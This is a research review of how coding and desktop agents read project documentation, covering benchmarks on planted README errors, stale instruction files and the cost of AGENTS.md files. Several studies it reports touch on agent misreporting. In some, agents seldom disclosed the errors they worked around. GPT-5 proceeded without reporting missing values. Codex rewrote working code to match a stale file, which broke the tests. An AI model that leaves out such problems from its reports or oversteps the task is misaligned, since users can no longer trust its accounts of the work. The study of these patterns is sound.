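
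Zhang and colleagues also compared their agent, which found the right source for 73.8% of the projects, with the earlier CompileAgent, which found it for 46.2%. They noticed that CompileAgent tended to open build scripts such as Makefiles, which are long and written for machines, and then stop looking for the explanation written for people. But SetupAgent did better with configuration files than with text files, perhaps because the configuration of an automatic testing service is often short, while a Makefile can run to hundreds of lines. An agent can't safely assume that either prose or configuration is always the better guide.

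HerAgent ignores the division into sections. Li and colleagues have a model read each file that looks relevant, copy out every command and sort the commands by whether they install, test or run the project. The agent is then less likely to miss a test command that was under the wrong heading. But copying a command out of its section also removes the information about who it was for. Tidetable's two installation commands would go into the same group, and the agent would have to work out from the commands alone which one was for contributors.

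### Which documents coding agents open

Installamatic and OSS-Build-Agent are designed to read documentation. In *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, Gao and Chen (2026) studied what agents do in ordinary work. They took 557 sessions, most of them with Claude Code, from a collection contributed by developers. They extracted 94,813 actions from the logs and used file names and locations to identify 3,033 that involved documentation. These included 1,615 in which the agent read or searched a document and 1,401 in which it wrote or edited one.

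| Type of document | Share of the 1,615 times agents read or searched documentation |
|---|---|
| Agent instruction files | 33.7% |
| Working notes, such as plans and logs that agents write for themselves | 23.7% |
| Configuration files | 12.1% |
| Task descriptions and requirements | 8.0% |
| READMEs | 5.5% |
| References for programming interfaces | 2.3% |
| Installation and deployment guides | 1.5% |

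Contributing files are the most common place for installation instructions in the 40 Python projects, but they account for only one of the 3,033 actions.

The comparison isn't entirely fair. Developers mostly share sessions about their own projects, which they have usually installed already, so their agents had less reason to look up installation steps. Some of the same information may have been in the agent instruction files. The table probably understates the importance of those files, because an agent that loads one automatically at the start of a session leaves no record of reading it. The share for working notes is less certain, since a language model assigned many of those labels and nobody checked them by hand. Still, the results suggest that maintainers who want agents to run the right tests shouldn't rely on the agents to open the contributing file.

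Gao and Chen had also expected to see agents follow links from one document to another, but recorded no instance of it. Agents that don't follow links could miss guidance that a README leaves to a separate page. However, Gao and Chen may have missed some cases, because a followed link is hard to recognise in a log. If an agent reads tidetable's README and then opens the contributing file it mentions, the log contains two reads and no reason for the second. In 27% of cases, the action after reading a document was to read another, and some of those agents may have been following a reference. OSS-Build-Agent shows that models can follow links when the software around them prompts them to. Gao and Chen cautiously conclude that researchers should study self-contained documents instead of assuming that agents will follow links.

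After a failed test, a failed build or a tool error, agents turned first to the documentation in only 5.4% of 2,034 cases. They read code first in 31.0% and simply tried again in 19.9%. They were also less likely than usual to run a test shortly after consulting a document. An agent that has taken commands from the wrong section may therefore continue for some time before the mistake shows up, and then look for the cause in the code.

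### Reaching the right website but not the right page

The same problems arise outside programming. *DocOS* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate desktop applications by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The benchmark has 817 unusual tasks in 20 applications, such as creating a particular kind of configuration in the programming tool PyCharm. An agent has 15 steps to find the relevant page of the official documentation on the web, then 50 steps to carry out the task.

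Liu and colleagues judged each search by comparing the web address where the agent ended up with the correct one. For four of the six models, about the first half of the correct address matched on average, so the agents had often reached the right website or the right part of it. But five of the six models reached the correct page in fewer than 4% of cases. In a sample of failures that Liu and colleagues examined, the most prominent search problem was that agents reached the official documentation but stayed on a loosely relevant section, a distractor with steps that an agent can carry out but that the user doesn't need. Other agents relied on blogs and unofficial tutorials, or started the task without looking anything up.

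The sixth model, Qwen3-VL-8B, reached the correct page in 42% of cases, far more often than any other, but completed only 4.2% of the tasks. The most successful model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, completed 17.3% and hardly ever found the right page. When Liu and colleagues gave each agent the correct document, success rates rose by 0.15 to 1.08 percentage points. Some agents opened the right menu but never changed the setting, or didn't first switch to the necessary mode. All six models were small, with four to eight billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), so the leading agents of late 2026 would probably do much better. The small benefit from the right document is harder to dismiss, because it resembles the results for Installamatic and OSS-Build-Agent.

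| Source | Agent and task | Success rate with the agent's own search | Success rate with the right documents supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milliken and colleagues | Installamatic, installing the same 34 Python projects | 31% to 34% | 34.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | OSS-Build-Agent with o3-mini, compiling C and C++ projects | 63.1% | 68.2% |
| Liu and colleagues | UI-TARS-1.5-7B, using desktop applications | 17.3% | 18.0% |

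In all three studies, most of the failures remained when the agent no longer had to search.

### Rewriting the documentation itself

An older study, *EASYTOOL* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2024), had more success by changing what the documentation said. It looked at agents that use online services, such as one that provides weather data for pilots, and found three faults in the services' manuals. Their formats differed, they contained a lot of useless material such as web addresses and identification numbers, and they often lacked important information, especially examples of when and how to use the service.

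The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite every manual in one format. Each new manual began with a short description of what the service does, then listed its functions, with an example of when someone would use each one and suitable values filled in. In one large collection, this cut the average manual from 2,530 tokens to 748. On difficult requests that required several services, ChatGPT's success rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 15.0% with the original manuals to 52.8% with the new ones. GPT-4's own rate rose from 46.0% to 70.0%.

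The shorter descriptions also made the right service easier to find. When Yuan and colleagues used the same search method on the old and new descriptions, its score for putting a suitable service at the top of the list rose from 45.7 to 76.7 out of 100. This is better evidence than the plots from the 40 Python projects, because the services and requests stayed the same and only the documentation changed.

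The models are several generations old, and newer ones probably cope better with an untidy manual. The useless material was also mostly irrelevant content, which is easier to remove safely than a section written for another reader. A program can delete identification numbers from a manual without knowing the agent's task, but it can't decide whether to delete tidetable's contributing section unless it knows whether the agent is using the library or repairing it.

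## READMEs with planted errors: do agents notice?

FastAPI's README contained no mistakes, but many others do. In a survey cited by Eliseeva and colleagues, 63% of developers named inappropriate installation instructions as a common problem. Kuang and colleagues tested how agents handle such instructions by planting errors in working READMEs. Their benchmark, EnConda-Bench, measures whether an agent recognises the errors, can correct them and ends up with a working project.

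### How Kuang and colleagues planted the errors

Kuang and colleagues collected Python projects, mostly from existing benchmarks, and had annotators set them up by hand to remove any with a faulty README, which left 323. Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote 1,772 faulty versions of these projects' READMEs, usually by changing only a sentence or two. Each version had two errors, and the models recorded what was wrong and how to correct it.

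| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Installing dependencies | The README lists a package that the project doesn't need and that conflicts with one it does |
| Using a command | The README gives `bob build` as the build command, but the project uses a different program, GNU Make |
| File path | The README for comma10k, a collection of driving images, gives the wrong name for the image folder |
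| Order of steps | The reader installs the packages before creating the virtual environment (a separate set of Python packages for one project) that should contain them |
| Version | The README lists Python 3.6 as supported, but the project needs 3.8 or later |
| Other | The README leaves out an explanation that the reader needs |

The examples of a command, a path and a version come from the benchmark, and the others illustrate its definitions.

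Kuang and colleagues wanted only errors that stop the setup. They had GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, turn each faulty README into a script without correcting anything, and discarded the errors if the script still worked. They avoided stronger models at this step because those might have fixed the instructions unasked. GPT-4.1-mini and then human reviewers checked the rest, which left 1,230 READMEs with 2,460 errors. Kuang and colleagues split and recombined these to vary the difficulty. The finished benchmark has 4,201 READMEs, with from one to more than ten errors each. It contains 9,471 errors in total, so each of the 2,460 appears about four times on average.

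This selection leaves out the errors that are hardest to notice. The benchmark includes an unneeded package only if it breaks the installation, not if it just wastes disk space. It would also exclude a README that gave tidetable's heights in feet instead of metres.

### From naming an error to a working project

Suppose tidetable needs Python 3.8 and its README now lists 3.6. The agent receives the README and a list of the project's files. It should name the type of error (version), describe it (the listed version is too old) and propose a fix (use Python 3.8). It must also write a script that sets up the project in a container and runs the tests. GPT-4.1-mini compares the description and the fix with the recorded answers, and the script counts as a success only if the test run finishes normally.

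An agent can do well at one stage and fail at the next. Kuang and colleagues found that some models named the right type of error but didn't find the faulty command, while others proposed the right fix but left it out of the script.

| Agent and model | Recall of error types | Precision of error types | Correct descriptions | Correct fixes | Working setups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools, GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 33.4% | 39.6% | 18.2% | 1.5% |
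| No tools, Claude 4 Sonnet | 80.6% | 37.1% | 45.1% | 28.5% | 3.1% |
| Installamatic, Claude 4 Sonnet | 75.3% | 41.9% | 50.7% | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| OpenHands, Claude 4 Sonnet | 87.5% | 48.0% | 54.2% | 36.1% | 10.6% |
| Repo2Run, Claude 4 Sonnet | 77.5% | 49.5% | 52.2% | 47.3% | 22.9% |

Recall here is the share of planted errors whose type the agent named, and precision is the share of the agent's reports that were correct. GPT-4.1 missed fewer than one error in ten, but two-thirds of its reports were false alarms. On a README with two errors, it would report about five, and about two of those reports would be correct.

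An agent can easily achieve high recall by naming every error type. The READMEs have 2.25 errors on average, so an agent that named all six types every time would have perfect recall and a precision of up to 37.5%. GPT-4.1's results are close to that. The models generally reported too many errors of every type, and they often chose "other" when they were unsure. They were better at spotting faulty commands than faulty paths, which an agent can recognise only by comparing the README with the project's files.

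Kuang and colleagues also told the agents in the prompt to look for errors and listed the six types, so the recall figures show how well an agent checks a README it has reason to distrust. An agent that is simply installing a project would probably notice less. The researchers also told the agents to install from the local repository rather than the public package index, an instruction that would have steered Installamatic away from the command it took from FastAPI's README.

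With the same model, the share of working setups ranged from 3.1% to 22.9%, depending on the agent software around it. The most successful agent was Repo2Run, which Hu, Peng and colleagues introduced in *Repo2Run* (2025). It works inside a container and tries commands one at a time. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) explains that Repo2Run saves a copy of the container before any command that might change it and restores the copy if the command fails. At the end, it turns the commands that worked into a Dockerfile. A bad command from a README therefore slows Repo2Run down a little but does no lasting damage.

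Repo2Run described the errors slightly less accurately than OpenHands but produced more than twice as many working setups. Its advantage must have come from what it did about the errors, which supports Kuang and colleagues' conclusion that agents are better at finding errors than at repairing them.

### The missing run on unedited READMEs

Readers can't tell from the last column how many of the failures the planted errors caused, because Kuang and colleagues report no run, in the paper or its appendix, in which the same agents used the original READMEs. The front page of *EnConda-Bench*, Tencent Youtu Research's repository for the benchmark's code and data, doesn't list one either.

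Other studies can't supply the missing baseline for EnConda-Bench, because their results differ too much. In *EvoConfig*, Guo, Kuang and colleagues (2026) ran Repo2Run with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, on 324 of Eliseeva and colleagues' Python projects with unedited READMEs, and got 71% of them working. Eliseeva and colleagues' best agent had managed less than 7%, but under a much stricter test. Guo and colleagues required only that a project's tests could run, whether or not they passed. The planted errors would have almost no effect if EnConda-Bench's true baseline were near 7%, and a very large one if it were near 71%.

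Kuang and colleagues also had annotators rate the difficulty of some tasks. They judged 23 of 100 tasks from EnConda-Bench to be hard, compared with 27 of 100 from Eliseeva and colleagues' benchmark. Kuang and colleagues take this as a sign that their errors are realistic, but it also suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the projects themselves. (The average ratings they publish, around 4 out of 5, are too high to fit these counts.)

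The way they selected the errors makes the results even harder to interpret. They kept errors that had defeated GPT-4.1-mini, which should lower the scores of models with similar weaknesses. Their check that the errors were valid was also weak. They define a valid error as one that stops the setup until someone corrects it, but the procedure they describe tests only the faulty README. A small model writing a script in one attempt will often fail even with a correct README, so a failed script doesn't prove that the planted error caused the failure.

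Many of the READMEs contain several errors, and the agent may have to repair all of them. Repo2Run with Claude 4 Sonnet proposed a correct fix for 47.3% of errors. If a README has two errors and the agent's chances of fixing them are independent, it will fix both 22% of the time, which is close to its actual success rate of 22.9%. The match may be a coincidence, since some READMEs have one error and others have many, but success falls fast as the number of errors grows.

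The comparison between agents still holds despite these objections, because all the agents worked from the same READMEs. But the models date from the first half of 2025, and newer agents are much better at setting up projects in general.

### Outdated instructions that fail when the agent follows them

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, November 2026) includes the comparison that EnConda-Bench lacks, though for agent instruction files instead of READMEs. The researchers found three real projects whose instruction files had an outdated line. For example, the AGENTS.md of pyflow, a tool for analysing Python code, gives the command `pytest tests/ifds` for one group of tests. The developers moved those tests to another folder in July 2026 and have since edited AGENTS.md twice without updating the line. An earlier survey cited in the paper flagged possibly outdated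 references to code in the instruction files of 23% of 356 repositories.

The researchers planted small bugs in the three projects and asked Claude Code to repair them, running it with two current models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each of the 22 tasks had three versions, in which the line was outdated, corrected or missing. Nothing else changed, so any consistent difference in the results must come from that line. The agents made 732 attempts in total.

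| What the outdated line gives | Runs using the old path: line outdated | Line corrected | Line removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| The location of some code | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The agents followed an outdated line when it was relevant to their task. Every repair ends with running the tests, so almost every agent ran the old test command. The steps for adding a component mattered mostly when the bug report was vague, because the agent then used them to decide where to start looking. But Sonnet searched the old folder in 12 of 20 runs even when the bug report named the right module. No task required the code whose location had changed, and the agents ignored the line that gave its old location.

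None of this affected the success rate. The agents repaired the bug in 242 of 244 runs with the outdated line, 240 with the corrected line and 242 with no line. An evaluator who checked only the repairs would have concluded that the outdated documentation was harmless.

The outdated test command wasted some effort and made the agents' checks less reliable. It finds no tests and ends with an error, but the agents had shortened its output with another command, such as `tail`, which prints only the last few lines. The shell then reported that `tail` had succeeded, so the error wasn't flagged. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, its first check of the repair ran no tests. It recovered each time, but needed 7.8 tool calls per run, compared with 5.8 with the corrected command. Haiku's runs varied too much to show a difference.

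When the line was missing, Sonnet had to work out how to run the tests and needed 7.8 calls, the same number as when the line was wrong. For this model and this command, only correcting the line reduced the number of calls.

The agents nearly always found a way around the error, usually by searching the repository, but they mentioned it in their final message in only 21 of the 133 runs in which they had used an old path. No agent corrected the instruction file or suggested that someone should. That wasn't part of the task, but the next agent will run into the same error.

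Three lines from three projects are too few to show which kinds of outdated instruction do the most harm, and the bugs were small. The experiment does show that a capable agent can follow a wrong instruction almost every time and still finish the job, as long as the mistake produces an error the agent can see.

### Outdated rules that never produce an error

An outdated rule about how to write code is more dangerous, because code that follows it may still run. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) compared wrong rules with no rules. Agents added functions to a project whose existing code followed good practice, such as storing money as a whole number of cents to avoid rounding errors. They worked with a written standard that agreed with the code, one that demanded something worse, such as storing money as decimal fractions, or no standard.

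| What the agent had besides the code | Choices made the better way |
|---|---|
| A standard that agreed with the code | 100% |
| No standard | 33% |
| A standard that demanded the worse way | 0% |

There were ten trials of each version and 3,385 choices in total. With the bad standard, no agent ever made the better choice. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an outdated standard is better than leaving it, because an agent without a standard at least sometimes copies the good existing code. This is consistent with the pyflow result, because an agent can learn a convention from existing code but has to search for the tests to learn where they are.

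Having no documentation isn't safe either. In another experiment, Mohammadi and colleagues removed every value that the agents needed for a task. In eight trials each, Claude Opus always reported the problem, while GPT-5 always carried on without reporting it.

An agent may notice that a bad rule conflicts with the code and still follow the rule. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the code used another. Claude Code and Codex followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex mentioned the conflict in 2 of 80. In 20 runs, it rewrote working code to match the file, and in 17 of those the project's own tests then failed.

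Xu and Wu then added a sentence to the user's personal instruction file, which applies to every project. It instructed agents to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation, and to report each inconsistency. The agents now followed the code in 91.4% of their choices, reported conflicts in every run and never rewrote working code. Codex could evidently spot the conflicts when asked, which is another reason to doubt that EnConda-Bench's recall figures apply to ordinary work.

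Xu and Wu attribute the agents' behaviour to how the text is labelled. The instruction file is labelled as an instruction and the code as tool output, which models learn to give lower priority as a protection against planted text. The success of the added sentence fits this explanation. If it is right, a README that an agent opens for itself should have less influence than an instruction file, because it is also labelled as tool output. Neither study tested this. Mohammadi and colleagues' standard was an ordinary file, but they told the agents to read it, which gave it the user's authority.

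The agents in Xu and Wu's study may not have been making a mistake. If a team decides to replace `print` with a proper logging system and updates its instruction file first, the file is right and the code is out of date, so an agent that follows the file is doing what the team wants. Xu and Wu's sentence would make that agent copy the old code. They tested only projects in which the file was the outdated source, and they didn't tell the agents this in the feature requests. Pointing out the conflict, as Claude Code did, is probably the best an agent can do without asking. Claude Code also followed the file less than half the time when the choice concerned money or configuration, so it didn't treat every rule as equally binding.

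### Outdated code and misleading comments

Models can also pick up outdated information from code. In *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 17 functions from well-known Python libraries whose developers had changed the arguments the functions accept. They asked two small models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and GPT-4.1-mini, to write code that called each function. When the prompt included only the old version of the function, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote a call that matched it in 15 of the 17 cases, and GPT-4.1-mini did so in 13. When the prompt included neither the old nor the new version, neither model wrote a call that matched the old one, but each wrote a correct call in only one case.

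The old code therefore hardly changed how often the models succeeded, but it did change how they failed. Instead of guesses that matched neither version, they wrote plausible calls to a function that no longer exists in that form. Most of these calls left out a new argument, which an agent would probably discover as soon as it ran the code. Adding the current version to the prompt cut the outdated calls to four and five, whichever version came first. Weng and colleagues gave the models no hint about which version was current. In their earlier trials, strong models could ignore the wrong version when it was clear which one the user wanted.

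The evidence on comments, the notes programmers write in their code, is less alarming. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) tested bug-fixing models on code whose comments described the faulty behaviour as intended. The models did the same as before or slightly worse. In *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026), correct comments raised a model's success rate at writing code by 17.2% on average, and comments describing a wrong solution to the same problem made no difference. Comments about a different problem lowered the rate by 20.8%. One might expect the reverse, since a wrong solution to the right problem should be easier to mistake for the right one.

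## Instruction files for coding agents: the right reader, but unneeded content

Developers write AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md for agents, so these files shouldn't mislead an agent the way FastAPI's README misled Installamatic. But an agent usually loads the whole file whatever its task, and much of it may be irrelevant. For example, tidetable's rule about testing on five versions of Python doesn't help an agent that is only correcting a spelling mistake. In experiments so far, instruction files have rarely changed whether an agent succeeds, but they have changed how much work it does.

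### How an instruction file enters the context

Claude Code adds CLAUDE.md to the conversation before the user's first request. According to Xu and Wu, the file goes in a user message directly after the system prompt, which contains the agent maker's instructions. Claude Code introduces the file by telling the model that the file's instructions override its default behaviour and that "you MUST follow them exactly as written". Codex also puts AGENTS.md in a user message, but without such an introduction. The emphasis may not matter much. In Xu and Wu's experiment with outdated files, Codex followed the file in 93.9% of its choices and Claude Code in 86.4%, though the two agents used different models.

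The instruction file therefore arrives with the same label as the user's request. Under the AGENTS.md format, the request overrides the file if the two conflict, but Claude Code's introduction omits this rule and only ranks the file above the model's defaults.

A large project can have several instruction files. The one in the main folder applies to the whole project, and one in a subfolder applies to the code in that subfolder. According to McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, Claude Code doesn't read a subfolder's file until it works in that subfolder. *Cortex* (2026) reports that Claude Code can also wait to load a single rule until it opens a particular kind of file, and that recent versions read AGENTS.md if a project has no CLAUDE.md. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that Mistral Vibe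 and OpenCode similarly load a subfolder's AGENTS.md when the agent reads a file in that subfolder.

Nesting partly addresses DAPLab's complaint about single files. If the rules for database indexes are in the database folder, an agent adjusting the look of a web page may never load them. But nesting sorts instructions by the code they apply to, not by the kind of task. An agent correcting a spelling mistake in a comment in tidetable's calculations folder would still load the rule about five versions of Python.

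### 138 tasks with and without an instruction file

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether instruction files help agents repair bugs and add features. The researchers used tasks from SWE-bench, a popular collection drawn from well-known Python projects, but none of the projects those tasks came from had an instruction file written by its developers. They therefore also built CTXBench, which has 138 tasks from 12 less popular Python projects that have such files. Its instruction files average 641 words and about ten sections.

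The tasks come from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. Many of these had only a vague description and no tests, so Gloaguen and colleagues had Codex write a detailed description of each task and tests to check the result. They reviewed the tests by hand and loosened them for 25 tasks, for example where a test required the exact wording of an error message.

Four combinations of agent and model attempted each task once under each of three conditions: with no instruction file, with a file the agent had written using the command its maker recommends for this (usually `/init`), and with the developers' own file. An attempt succeeded if it passed the new tests and didn't break the existing ones.

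| Agent and model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

On average, the generated files lowered the success rate by about 2 percentage points, and by 0.5 points on another 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench. Neither change was statistically significant. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 points, which was also not significant (p = 0.21). However, the success rate was about 4 points higher with the developers' files than with the generated ones, and this difference was significant (p = 0.038).

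Over all 552 attempts, the developers' files produced 13 more successes, 11 of them from Qwen, the weakest model. Claude Code, the most successful agent, did slightly worse with either kind of file than with none. Each agent made only one attempt per task and condition, so the individual rows of the table are less reliable than the averages.

The effect on cost was clearer. Generated files raised the average cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBench, and the developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

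These figures are from the latest version of the paper, and articles from early 2026 often give different ones. Osmani (2026), in *Stop Using /init for AGENTS.md*, cites the first version, in which generated files lowered success by 2% to 3% and developers' files raised it by about 4%. The revised gain for developers' files is smaller and not statistically significant, so neither version is good evidence that they help agents succeed.

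### Why the files raised the cost

Gloaguen and colleagues examined the agents' logs and found that they had mostly done what the files asked. For example, agents used uv, a program for installing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Part of this difference may come from the projects themselves, since a file is more likely to mention uv if the project uses it. But on the same tasks, agents used such tools more often with the file than without it.

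With an instruction file, the agents ran more tests, searched and read more files, and took three or four more steps per task on CTXBench. GPT-5.2 also used 14% to 22% more reasoning tokens (text in which a model works through a problem before acting), depending on the tasks and the kind of file.

The cost had no clear relation to the length of the file, so it probably depended more on what the instructions told the agent to do than on the amount of text. To check this, Gloaguen and colleagues removed one kind of section at a time from the generated files and ran GPT-5.2 again. Removing the sections on testing cut the cost of a task by 21% on CTXBench and by 16% on SWE-bench Lite, evidently because the agent ran fewer tests. The success rate didn't change significantly.

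They may still have been useful to the developers, however. Many instruction files ask for things that a success rate doesn't measure, such as a particular logging system or a full test run before every change. If an agent follows such an instruction, the developers get what they wanted even though the agent passes no more tests.

Descriptions of the project were less useful than instructions. Eight of the 12 developer-written files had an overview of the code, as did nearly all the files that Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Qwen generated. Most agents took about as many steps to reach the first file that needed changing as they did without the instruction files, although an overview should help them find the right part of the project faster. GPT-5.1 mini took more steps because it searched for the instruction files and read them, sometimes repeatedly, even though their text was already in its context.

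The overviews may have been redundant because agents could already find most of the same information in the README. Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all other documentation from the CTXBench projects and retested every agent except Claude Code. The generated files now raised success rates by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files.

Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that developers include only instructions that aren't in the README. Osmani goes further and recommends deleting any line that an agent could work out by reading the code, which is probably too strict. In the pyflow experiment by Mehtiyev and colleagues, Sonnet could find the test command without help, but it needed fewer tool calls when the instruction file gave the right one. A short line can be worth including if agents would otherwise look up the same thing in every session.

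### A smaller experiment with two agents

Khatri (2026) tested newer models in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* and also found no effect on success. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks from three Python projects, and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted the same 15 and two more. Each agent tried each of its tasks three times under each of three conditions: with no instruction file, with the whole file in its prompt, or with a set of pages on different topics and a hint to open them when needed. This produced 288 valid runs.

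| Condition | Success rate, Claude Code | Success rate, Codex | Runs of opshin's full test suite per attempt, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file | 53.3% | 58.8% | 3.67 |
| Whole file in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% | 2.44 |
| Pages to open when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% | 1.67 |

The experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Khatri calculated that it would have missed even a 30-point difference 43% of the time, and that detecting a 10-point difference reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks. Repeating the same tasks more often would have helped less than adding tasks, because the agents either always passed or always failed most tasks, whatever the condition.

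A typical AGENTS.md wouldn't have prevented two failures that Khatri analysed, since the agents weren't missing a fact about the project. One task, from a library for Google's Firebase service, required the code to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that waited for a refusal and then tried again. Another task, from opshin, a compiler for a specialised programming language, required an optimisation that the agent wrote in full but with a bug. Khatri then reran the Firebase task and another near miss, 36 times in all, and the instruction file never turned a consistent failure into a success.

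The last column of the table covers only opshin, whose AGENTS.md warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite less often and tested only the relevant parts, and its average time per attempt fell from 45 minutes to 34. Codex showed no such saving. This is a plausible example of an instruction that saves work, but the evidence is weak. The counts come from four tasks, one of which showed no reduction, and the result could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25). Khatri noticed the pattern only after the experiment and presents it as exploratory.

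### Faster or more expensive?

Opshin's warning is one way an instruction file could make an agent faster. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Codex 124 small tasks from ten projects, running each task with and without the developers' AGENTS.md. With the file, the median time fell 29%, from 99 seconds to 70, and median output tokens fell 17%.

This doesn't contradict the other studies' results on success, because Lulla and colleagues didn't measure whether the changes were correct. They only checked that a sample of 50 weren't empty or trivial.

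The result from Lulla and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the higher costs that Gloaguen and colleagues found, though the two studies differ partly because they measured different things. A task's cost includes everything the model reads at each step as well as what it writes. Lulla and colleagues found that the median amount of text written fell, but the median amount read rose by 3%. An agent can therefore finish sooner without costing much less.

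But Gloaguen and colleagues also found that agents took more steps and reasoned for longer. Khatri suggests that the studies disagree because one used Codex and the other Claude, so different tasks were hard enough to be informative for each agent. This can't be right, because Gloaguen and colleagues tested Codex too. Codex with GPT-5.2, a close relative of the model Lulla and colleagues used, took 13.6 steps per task with the developers' file and 12.1 without it.

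Osmani's explanation is that developers' files contain facts an agent can't discover, while generated files repeat what it would find anyway. This fits the difference in success between the two kinds of file, but not the cost results, since developers' files raised costs too.

The kinds of tasks and instructions may explain more. Lulla and colleagues chose only pull requests that changed at most 100 lines in at most five files, and half of the runs with AGENTS.md took 70 seconds or less, which leaves little time for extra testing. They also chose files that described the project's structure and conventions, and they suspect that this saved the agents some exploring. The logs from CTXBench offer little support for this, because overviews there didn't help agents reach the right code sooner. Still, if agents generally follow the instructions in these files, they should finish faster when told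 to avoid slow tests and slower when told to run more tests. Checking this would require running the same tasks with both kinds of instruction and measuring time, cost and correctness together.

### Whether unneeded text hides the rules that matter

Unneeded content could also distract the agent from the instructions it needs. Anthropic advises developers to keep CLAUDE.md under 200 lines, partly because longer files make Claude Code less likely to follow them.

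McMillan tested this with a simple rule to begin every new or modified function with the comment `// @tracked`. No agent wrote this comment without the rule, so each one indicated that the agent had obeyed. McMillan ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions, varying the rest of the file by adding realistic but unrelated instructions around the rule.

| Length of CLAUDE.md | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|
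| 25 lines | 60.0% |
| 100 lines | 65.2% |
| 250 lines | 67.7% |
| 500 lines | 64.0% |

The differences are no larger than chance would produce. Neither the rule's position in the file nor splitting the instructions among several files made a detectable difference. Compliance was also about the same when a second file contradicted the rule by forbidding comments inside functions (64.1%, compared with 63.7% without the contradiction).

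The agents still left out about a third of the comments. McMillan found much larger differences between tasks, with compliance ranging from 84.4% when the agent wrote a new button to 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall as the agent wrote more functions in the same session, though not steadily and not on every task. The work that follows an instruction may therefore weaken its influence more than the text around it does, but McMillan found this pattern only during the analysis and hasn't tested it separately. An instruction to add a comment with a fixed form is also much easier to follow than most instructions.

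Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, wrote scripts to check 6,541 changes by agents against the instruction files of 268 ordinary projects. Here, too, the agents followed the instructions more often than not, but they followed some consistently and others practically never. Compliance also varied between agents and between kinds of instruction.

In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 58 Python bugs that it could fix only some of the time, along with rules from public instruction files, some of them completely unsuited to the task. Its success rate was about the same with rules for other kinds of programming, such as advice on building web pages with React (58.6%), as with rules for Python (56.9%). The rate was 63.8% both with three files chosen at random and with a set of carefully selected rules. In another experiment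 on the same bugs, Claude Code did no worse with 50 rules than with none.

These results suggest that an agent can usually ignore irrelevant content in an instruction file. All seven sets of rules beat the 50.0% success rate without rules, so Zhang and colleagues also conclude that almost any rules improve performance, perhaps by making the agent more careful. But in their experiment with different numbers of rules, the agent repaired 60.3% of the same bugs with no rules. If the true rate without rules is near 60%, most of the apparent benefit disappears. All seven comparisons also used the same baseline, so one unlucky set of runs could have made every set of rules look helpful.

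Zhang and colleagues also removed 18 selected rules one at a time. Removing the rule against refactoring (reorganising) code unrelated to the task lowered success the most, by 20 points. Removing "follow code style", or any of a few other rules that told the agent to do something, raised success slightly. The researchers conclude that prohibitions help and positive instructions hurt. This would fit the extra work that Gloaguen and colleagues observed, since a prohibition rarely gives an agent more to do. But the pattern is based on seven rules and 35 tasks, and it disappears under a stricter definition of which rules made a difference.

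### Common mistakes in 100 instruction files

dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, studied how often real files contain unneeded or confusing material. They collected advice from 14 articles, derived six common mistakes from it, and looked for them in the instruction files of 100 popular projects. A language model searched for four of the mistakes, and one of the researchers checked its findings by hand.

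| Mistake | Files, before checking | Files, after checking |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats formatting rules that another program already enforces | 62 | 58 |
| Has 200 lines or more | 42 | No check needed |
| Includes instructions for rare, specialised tasks | 35 | 29 |
| Contradicts itself | 28 | 16 |
| Has never changed since its creation | 24 | No check needed |
| Refers to another document without explaining what it is for | 16 | 14 |

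Only nine files had none of these mistakes. The paper's summary gives the figures from before the check, which matters most for contradictions, because 12 of the 28 were false alarms.

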